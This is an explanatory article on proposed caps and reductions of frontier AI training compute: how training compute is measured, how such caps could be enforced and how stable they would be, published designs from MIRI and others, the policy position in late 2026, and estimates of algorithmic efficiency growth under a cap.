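# Caps and reductions on frontier AI training compute, and the stability of the transition

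## What a compute cap limits and what stability means

A compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on the computing power that developers may use to train AI systems. Its advocates want to hold back the most capable systems, called frontier models, until researchers know how to make stronger ones safe, and some would lower the limit over time. They see a competition in which each developer, and each state with its own developers, fears that restraint would hand the lead to a rival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call this a collective action problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to resolve it, though they acknowledge that the political will is missing.

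A cap is stricter than the compute thresholds in some existing laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes those thresholds as a first filter. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but may continue training. A cap at the same level would forbid the training run.

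### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

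For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, derives the factor of six in its method notes, *Estimation*. Passing one token (a word or a piece of one) through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training on the same data twice doubles the total number of operations. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

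Training a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP (6 × 3 × 10^10 × 5.6 × 10^12).

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak. At 40%, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days, which is a thousand H100s for a month. An inspector who knows the model's design can therefore check whether the developer's figure is consistent with the chips and hours used.

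A cap has to specify whether "training compute" includes the further rounds of training that developers use to refine a model after the long first phase (pretraining). Heim and Koessler would exclude those rounds, arguing that they usually took around 1% of the total compute and that downstream developers repeat them too often for anyone to keep measuring them. But Heim and Koessler were writing just before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and those models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A cap that ignored this phase would now leave a large loophole, so "training compute" here means all the operations that go into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on.

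### The size and growth of the largest runs

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the compute in the worked example. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

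A model from mid-2025 still holds the record mainly because developers of closed models, those whose parameters stay private, publish no compute figures for their 2026 releases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies, of which only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run, and neither trains at the frontier. If the fivefold trend continued from Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would be near 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this extrapolation.

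Even the Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that both numbers rest on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it may be off by a factor of 3, "likely" if by a factor of 10, and "speculative" if by a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is labeled "speculative". If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is more than two years of growth, so an outside estimate this uncertain could not settle whether a developer had kept to a cap.

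The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of the compute used in training runs. Developers have made up the difference partly by training for longer, which Epoch AI calculates accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and partly by using a growing share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. New sites also take time to build, and Epoch AI guesses that each further tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year between plan and product. Growth may well slow without a cap, so an estimate of a cap's effect has to subtract that slowdown.

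### Why the limit falls on compute

AI progress depends on data and training methods as well as compute, but data and methods are information, which is easy to copy and hard to count. Compute requires physical chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute a usable point of control. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. An owner or a government can deny a user access to chips. Anyone with access to the machines can count the operations. Few firms can make the chips.

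Enforcing a cap depends heavily on the last property, the concentration of the chip supply chain. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips and dominates their packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory. Because there are so few plants, they expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They claim only that this is technically feasible, not that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States would all agree to it. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

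A hold on the factories does not affect chips already sold. By the end of 2025, these amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts AI chips by how many H100s would match their performance. Some have ended up where they were not supposed to. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds this gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips.

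Compute is also only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy because some large models are harmless, some small models are harmful, and rising algorithmic efficiency means the same compute yields a more capable model over time. They defend using it because better proxies, such as tests of what a model can do, are harder to measure and available only after training.

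### Four quantities a cap can limit

The simplest cap applies to a single training run and prohibits training any model with more than a set number of FLOP. This leaves most of a developer's research unrestricted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went into the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6%, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than operations, but the share was less than a quarter at all three. A cap per run also doesn't limit the number of runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than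 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

A cap on the stock of chips closes both gaps, since experiments and final runs use the same chips, but serving customers uses them too. OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to research and to external inference (running finished models for outside customers), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommender systems, image generators, biology models and much else. A cap on all chips would limit these uses as well, while a cap on only the frontier developers' chips would leave a large supply that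 somebody could rent.

Regulators could instead limit how fast training compute grows. If the largest run could only double each year, it would be 8 times larger after three years, compared with 125 times at the present pace. This rule would avoid an argument about the right absolute level, but the parties would still need to agree on a starting figure. Developers do not publish this figure, so each would have a reason to overstate its own.

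The fourth option limits the share of a developer's compute that goes to research and training, but does not limit external inference. This protects customers and revenue, which should make it easier to accept. However, developers make synthetic data by running a finished model, so on the chip this work looks like inference even though its purpose is research. The amount of research compute allowed also grows with the developer's total compute. If a rule halved OpenAI's research share, one doubling of the company's chips would bring its research compute back to the earlier level. At the fourfold yearly growth of 2024 and 2025, that would take six months.

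Designers can combine limits on training runs with limits on chips. Scher and colleagues, for example, would limit runs and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on chips makes the limit on runs much harder to evade.

### Four meanings of stability

People who say that a cap would stabilise or destabilise the competition often mean different things. Three of the four possible meanings concern incentives. In game theory, an arrangement is stable if no party can do better by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Here the change might be speeding up, attacking or cheating. The fourth meaning concerns the technology.

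Stability against racing means that no one gains by speeding up. Without it, a developer shortens its safety tests because it expects its rivals to shorten theirs. A cap that binds everyone stops developers from racing through ever larger training runs. They may still race to improve their methods and data, or to be best placed when the cap ends.

Stability against attack means that no one gains by sabotage or a military strike. Among the risks of advanced AI, Scher and colleagues include capabilities that undermine deterrence and give states a reason to strike first. A cap can reduce this risk by keeping such capabilities out of reach. But it can also concentrate chips in a few declared sites, which makes them easier to inspect and to attack.

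Stability against cheating means that no party gains by secretly breaking the rules or by leaving the agreement. A breakout is a secret or open advance beyond the cap, aimed at gaining a lead before others can respond. Deep reductions increase the advantage from a given amount of cheating, because that advantage depends on how much compute the other parties are allowed. Suppose, for illustration, that a state hides 50,000 H100-equivalents. The hidden chips add 5% to its stock if the agreement permits it a million, but double its stock if the agreement permits it only 50,000.

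The last meaning of stability is smoothness, the absence of sudden jumps in capability. A cap could threaten smoothness by creating an overhang, a buildup of unused chips or methods that could all come into use at once. If a cap froze the size of training runs for three years while the computing power of chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would end the period selling almost 16 times as much computing power per quarter as at the start.

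The last two conflict. Dismantling chips shrinks the overhang but raises the value of whatever a cheater has hidden, while leaving the chips in place does the reverse. Anyone who claims that a cap is stabilising therefore needs to specify which kind of stability they mean, and at what stage of the cap.

### The stages of a cap

A cap goes through five stages, each of which can fail in a different way. The transition period, when the rules are changing and the parties have the most reason to act early, runs from the announcement until the cap is fully in force and can be checked, and again from when the cap starts to be relaxed until it ends.

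1. Announcement: developers learn that a limit is coming and may hurry to start their largest runs and buy chips before it applies.
2. Entry into force: inspectors have to find the chips that already exist, and any that a party manages to hide on that day can serve a secret project later.
3. Steps down (reductions, in which the limit falls on a schedule): a violation takes fewer chips at each lower level, and a small site is harder to find than a large one.
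4. Hold, the period in which the cap is in force and the parties comply: methods improve and chips may pile up, so the same limit permits more capable models and a breakout could go further in less time.
5. Relaxation, which may follow a fixed date or an agreed condition for raising the cap: the parties prepare for the restart in advance, and the race resumes with whatever overhang the hold has left.

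## The caps that have been proposed and how their levels were chosen

Researchers and campaigners have published designs for each of the four kinds of limit. They disagree about both the unit and the level. A low limit gives more protection if we misjudge which models are dangerous, but it makes violations harder to find.

### Limits on a single training run

One of the earliest proposals came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He called for a ceiling on the compute that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system, but gave no number. He wanted the ceiling lowered over the years to offset rising algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the ceiling must fall at the same rate to keep capability constant. A ceiling of 10^24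 FLOP would drop to about 10^23 in two years and to 10^22 in a little over four. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since added a halt to making more and better AI chips, in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed specific compute limits in a draft treaty. Member states would ban the training, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and regulate the safety of those above 10^21. GPT-4 was already twenty times over the upper limit, so member states would have had to withdraw it. They would review that limit at least once a year, because Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to take less and less compute to build.

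In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an agreement with the same ban at 10^24 FLOP but more lenient rules for existing models. People could go on using these models, however large they are, and developers could refine them further up to a separate limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sets that limit at 10^23 FLOP. The limit is separate because if the original training counted towards the total, any refinement of a frontier model would break the ban. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. The parties could also agree exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, which could later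 admit other states.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites supports these thresholds, but how well depends on the precision of the chips' arithmetic. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, the same run would take about five years. At MIRI's faster rate, a cluster of the permitted size would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold in about a week. A cap therefore has to specify which operations count. Miotti and Wasil defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, so read literally, their treaty would not cover most modern training, which uses numbers with fewer bits.

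### Why MIRI would set the limit below the frontier

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars and takes one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, so it has to explain why it would ban new models that are much smaller.

MIRI's main reason for its threshold is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing the next token falls as training compute grows, but they don't directly predict what the model will be able to do, and they hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI describes its threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It makes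 a second gamble by leaving training runs below 10^22 FLOP unchecked for forbidden new methods.

Dangerous capabilities might also be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

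The third reason makes the limit less severe than it looks. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. Two strong open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), fall within that range. So on MIRI's assumptions, the ban would still permit new models of roughly their quality. MIRI suspects the true rate is faster than threefold a year.

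Violations of a higher limit would be easier for inspectors to detect, since 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI gave this advantage little weight, and concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s.

MIRI's reasons support a limit well below the frontier, but not 10^24 FLOP in particular. The same uncertainty could justify 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. The choice of level also depends on the cap's purpose. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want a limit so low that no new model ever surpasses the existing ones, whereas MIRI would accept some progress if it knew that superintelligence was still far off.

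### A limit on growth

The "0.2 OOMs/year" target, which people concerned about AI risk debated online in 2023, would let the largest training run keep growing, but slowly. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the target allows yearly growth by a factor of 10^0.2, about 1.6. At that rate the largest run would double in size every 18 months, whereas it now grows fivefold every year.

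The rate, 0.2 OOMs a year, is slightly above Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. One participant in the debate defended this choice by arguing that slower growth would leave a constant overhang, which somebody could use to rush ahead. Another replied that policing such defectors might be easier than making advanced AI safe in a hurry. But the overhang would build up even at this rate, because the computing power of newly sold chips is growing faster.

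### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would cooperate on what Semafor describes as a temporary pause of frontier research, and would coordinate before either seriously regulated its own developers. They would modify data centres so that the chips could only run finished models, and make all AI research public.

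A month later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed measures that the United States could take by itself. As a stopgap, developers would first have to use all their compute for external inference, which amounts to a pause in training. After that, they would have to use at least 70% for external inference and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

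Because companies would have to publish their safety experiments, auditors would not need to judge whether an experiment serves safety or capability, and many serve both. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some redactions and start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let external inference contribute to research.

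The 70% and 25% are examples, and regulators would adjust them as they measured how fast capabilities were rising. The group assumes that published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective research share is 10%. For a developer that now spends half its compute on research, that is a fivefold cut. If the developer's total compute grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, its effective research compute would return to its old level in 14 months, so regulators would probably have to adjust the percentages.

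A version from November 2026 replaces the two floors with one ceiling. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let a company spend at most 15% of its compute on capabilities research. In their illustration of a company's accounts, capabilities research starts at 64% of compute and 19% goes to customers. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it with the help of AI, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Classifying jobs requires the judgement that the August design avoided. Larsen and Dean say they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, and they would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also serves safety. Their model, whose inputs are assumptions, gives a delay of about a year if the cap starts in January 2027. They consider that too short to make AI safe and would use the year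 to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes capping the absolute amount of compute that a company may use for research each year, so that it could not raise its limit by growing. Below this cap, he would add a tax that rises with research compute and spares small developers. He reasons that a cap suits sudden harms, such as a catastrophe, because it directly limits the amount of compute, while a tax suits harms that grow gradually and lets the most valuable work continue. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. Companies with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress, would get a higher research cap.

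Calero proposes no cap levels. He points out two weaknesses: a company might split itself into several legal entities, and a cap that only the leaders reach lets the followers catch up.

### A limit on chips that can train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in a Project Syndicate op-ed, which Mint printed in English. Under the proposal, states would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. Some of these chips would have the design and parameters of one approved model built into their circuits. As inference-only chips became plentiful, states would phase out the old training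 chips.

The pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared work in internationally governed "preserves". The plan assumes that the United States and China would both want a pause if each could confirm that the other was complying.

The hardwired pause has no threshold in FLOP. In effect it holds capability near the existing frontier, because larger training runs are easier to detect. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and he thinks a violator could hardly hide work on that scale. MIRI's limit would require inspectors to find a thousand chips running for a month. The hardwired pause is easier to enforce but leaves a smaller safety margin, because a violator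 who stayed just below the frontier could use far fewer chips, and the models already in use might prove more dangerous than expected.

The plan is strongest at controlling new production. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. *The Closing Window* (2026), however, rates existing chips as considerably more difficult to track than new ones, and Eichengreen and colleagues concede that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete chip census. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones. Until the old chips were replaced, states would have to verify that nobody was training on them, just as they would under a cap in FLOP.

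The table compares the more detailed designs, and Yudkowsky's for reference.

| Design | Quantity and level | Who is covered | What stays allowed | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | FLOP per run; no figure, falling over time | Everyone, including militaries | Runs under the ceiling | States, by agreement |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | FLOP per system; ban above 10^24, regulation above 10^21 | Civilian and military developers in member states | Systems under the ban, with safeguards above 10^21 | Member states, later an international agency |
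| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | FLOP per run; ban above 10^24, approval from 10^22, post-training limit of 10^23; 16 H100-equivalents per unmonitored site | All countries, as far as possible | Existing models; agreed exemptions | A coalition led by the US and China |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Share of compute; at least 70% external inference and 25% published safety research | US frontier developers | The remaining 5% for any research | US government, through auditors |
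| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | Share of compute; at most 15% capabilities research | AI companies | Customer service, safety research | Independent auditors; regulators if it becomes law |
| Calero | Research compute per company per year, with a tax below the cap and a limit per run; no figures | AI companies; small ones pay no tax | More research with an approved safety case | A central public body |
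| Eichengreen and colleagues, October 2026 | Training-capable chips; no new production | US and China, preferably more states | Inference-only chips; scientific preserves | States that control the supply chain |

### Objections and replies

US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks giving China a decisive advantage, as The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reported in June 2026. Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers depend on American progress, because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese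 AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if it had no leader to follow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, stresses hardware instead, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

These estimates concern something that has never happened, and some are less favourable. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Even the more generous estimates support a domestic cap of about a year at most. The AI Futures Project accepts that a longer cap needs China's participation.

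Some critics doubt that an agreement with China would hold. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified. It credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping other countries from building weapons. Eichengreen and colleagues are encouraged by the same history. They argue that states in a lasting relationship have reason to comply, because they may lose more if the agreement later collapses than they gain immediately by cheating. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring for AI if a single violator could reach superintelligence, because that could defeat the purpose of a cap, whereas efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons continued after four more states acquired them.

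The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, especially if regulators did it badly (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). It wants measures that do not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, do not slow the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. It would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research in advance, and wait until one was crossed before giving companies incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest work.

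A uniform compute limit partly addresses this concern. The AI Futures Project notes that officials could not easily use it to punish a company they disliked, since it applies equally to all frontier developers, whereas a regime that judges each company's risk leaves more to discretion. But the group admits that a fixed share has a serious flaw, because most of the extra time it provides comes while capabilities are still relatively low, when time is worth less. The group therefore considers a well-run system of risk limits better in principle.

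Calero accepts that a slowdown may become necessary but objects to short bans on large training runs, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. He argues that preparation is most useful just before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study systems close to the one they fear. A pause that ends before then only postpones this period, and may shorten it, because chips and methods keep improving during the pause and progress is faster afterwards. He also objects that a limit on final runs does not restrict the experiments that produce most improvements in methods.

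MIRI's agreement partly answers both points, because it could last for decades and restricts research as well as training. That makes it far more intrusive than a cap on training runs alone. Calero concedes that a full pause could be right if harm rises abruptly with capability and there are no good warning signs, which is close to how MIRI sees the situation.

### The policy position in late 2026

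Neither the United States nor China has adopted a cap. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported after the hardwired-pause paper appeared. Pressure for a slowdown has come largely from inside the industry, and most of it is for measures weaker than a limit on compute.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company had loosened its own pledge to halt dangerous work earlier in the year, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing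 automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories do not want a pause now but want the means to slow down later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists his three steps as independent reviewers inside the companies, common safety standards among democracies, and eventually global agreements. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these commitments limits compute.

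The two bills before Congress that Fist and colleagues describe concern disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes closer to a cap, since it would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States. It would stop that capacity from growing but leave developers free to train on the chips they have.

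In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes instead that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and he committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

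## How fast capabilities grow under a cap

A fixed cap slows AI progress without stopping it, because developers go on finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Researchers call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency, though it includes better data as well as better algorithms. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced an equally capable model with the methods of some base year. If the cap is C and efficiency rises by a factor of a each year, the largest permitted run after t years has an effective compute of

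E(t) = C × a^t

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect when the largest existing model has used 5 × 10^26, as Grok 4 did. New runs are then limited to 1/500 of that compute. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a each year, they match that model after ln 500 / ln a years. This is about 5.7 years at a = 3, 3.5 at a = 6, 2.2 at a = 16 and 1.5 at a = 60. Researchers have published estimates at all four values, and the choice among them changes the catch-up time more than a tenfold change in the cap would.

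To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to divide the cap every year by a, the factor by which efficiency grows annually. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would stand at 3.7 × 10^22 after three years if a = 3, and at 4.6 × 10^21 if a = 6. At the speed MIRI assumes, the 16 H100s that its agreement permits outside monitored sites would finish a training run at the lower cap in about three and a half days. Regulators would also need to know a. If they cut the cap threefold a year while efficiency rose sixfold, effective compute would still double every year.

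Without a cap, compute grows too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent frontier runs, and a = 3, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, against threefold under a fixed cap. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the difference in capability is smaller than the difference in compute. On a log scale, the cap removes about 60% of the growth at a = 3 and a little under half at a = 6.

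Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result from test scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. On their scale, frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that models would still improve by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute stopped growing. On that estimate, a cap at the current frontier would roughly halve the rate of progress. A cap below the frontier would first set new models back, and they would then improve at the slower rate.

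These calculations assume that the cap leaves a unchanged, which may be wrong. Scarce compute could make better methods harder to find, while AI systems that do research could make them easier to find.

### Why estimates of efficiency growth disagree

Researchers can't observe *a* directly, so they estimate it from models whose training compute, release date and test scores they know. Two methods are common, and both are limited by a shortage of data because most frontier developers keep their compute figures private.

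Aaron Scher used the simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. His models date from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels is a sixteenfold reduction per year, and an average using his own weights is almost sixtyfold. Each line uses only a handful of models, and the results for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold.

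One reader objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used a great deal of compute for the quality they got, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. Other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher expects a factor of 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

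Ho and colleagues used a statistical model instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability compute adds by itself, they compared Meta's Llama models within each family, where models differ in size but are trained with the same methods. They attribute the rest of the progress over time to efficiency, which by their central estimate grows sixfold a year. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and with statistical error the range is 1 to 50.

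The threefold rate, which MIRI used to set its thresholds, comes from an earlier paper, published in 2024, and covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, reviewed the literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He acknowledges that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this might change the estimate a lot in either direction. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower estimate of two- to sixfold.

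*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 models on one test, MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. It separates the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress alone reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year.

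| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (a) | Years for a 10^24 FLOP run to match 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, as listed by Epoch AI | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 5.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6 (1–50) | 3.5 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI | All training | 10 (2–50) | 2.7 |
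| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60 | 1.5 |

The years in the last column are arithmetic from the central estimates, and none of them is a forecast.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figures measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage, so their progress may well be slower. If a cap left existing models in use, developers would be catching up for as long as their new models were weaker than the old ones, and the higher rates could apply. Once the new models drew level, developers would have nothing better to copy. The shorter times in the table could therefore be right for regaining the old frontier but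 far too short for anything beyond it.

### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Researchers need compute to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much they had needed in the past. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

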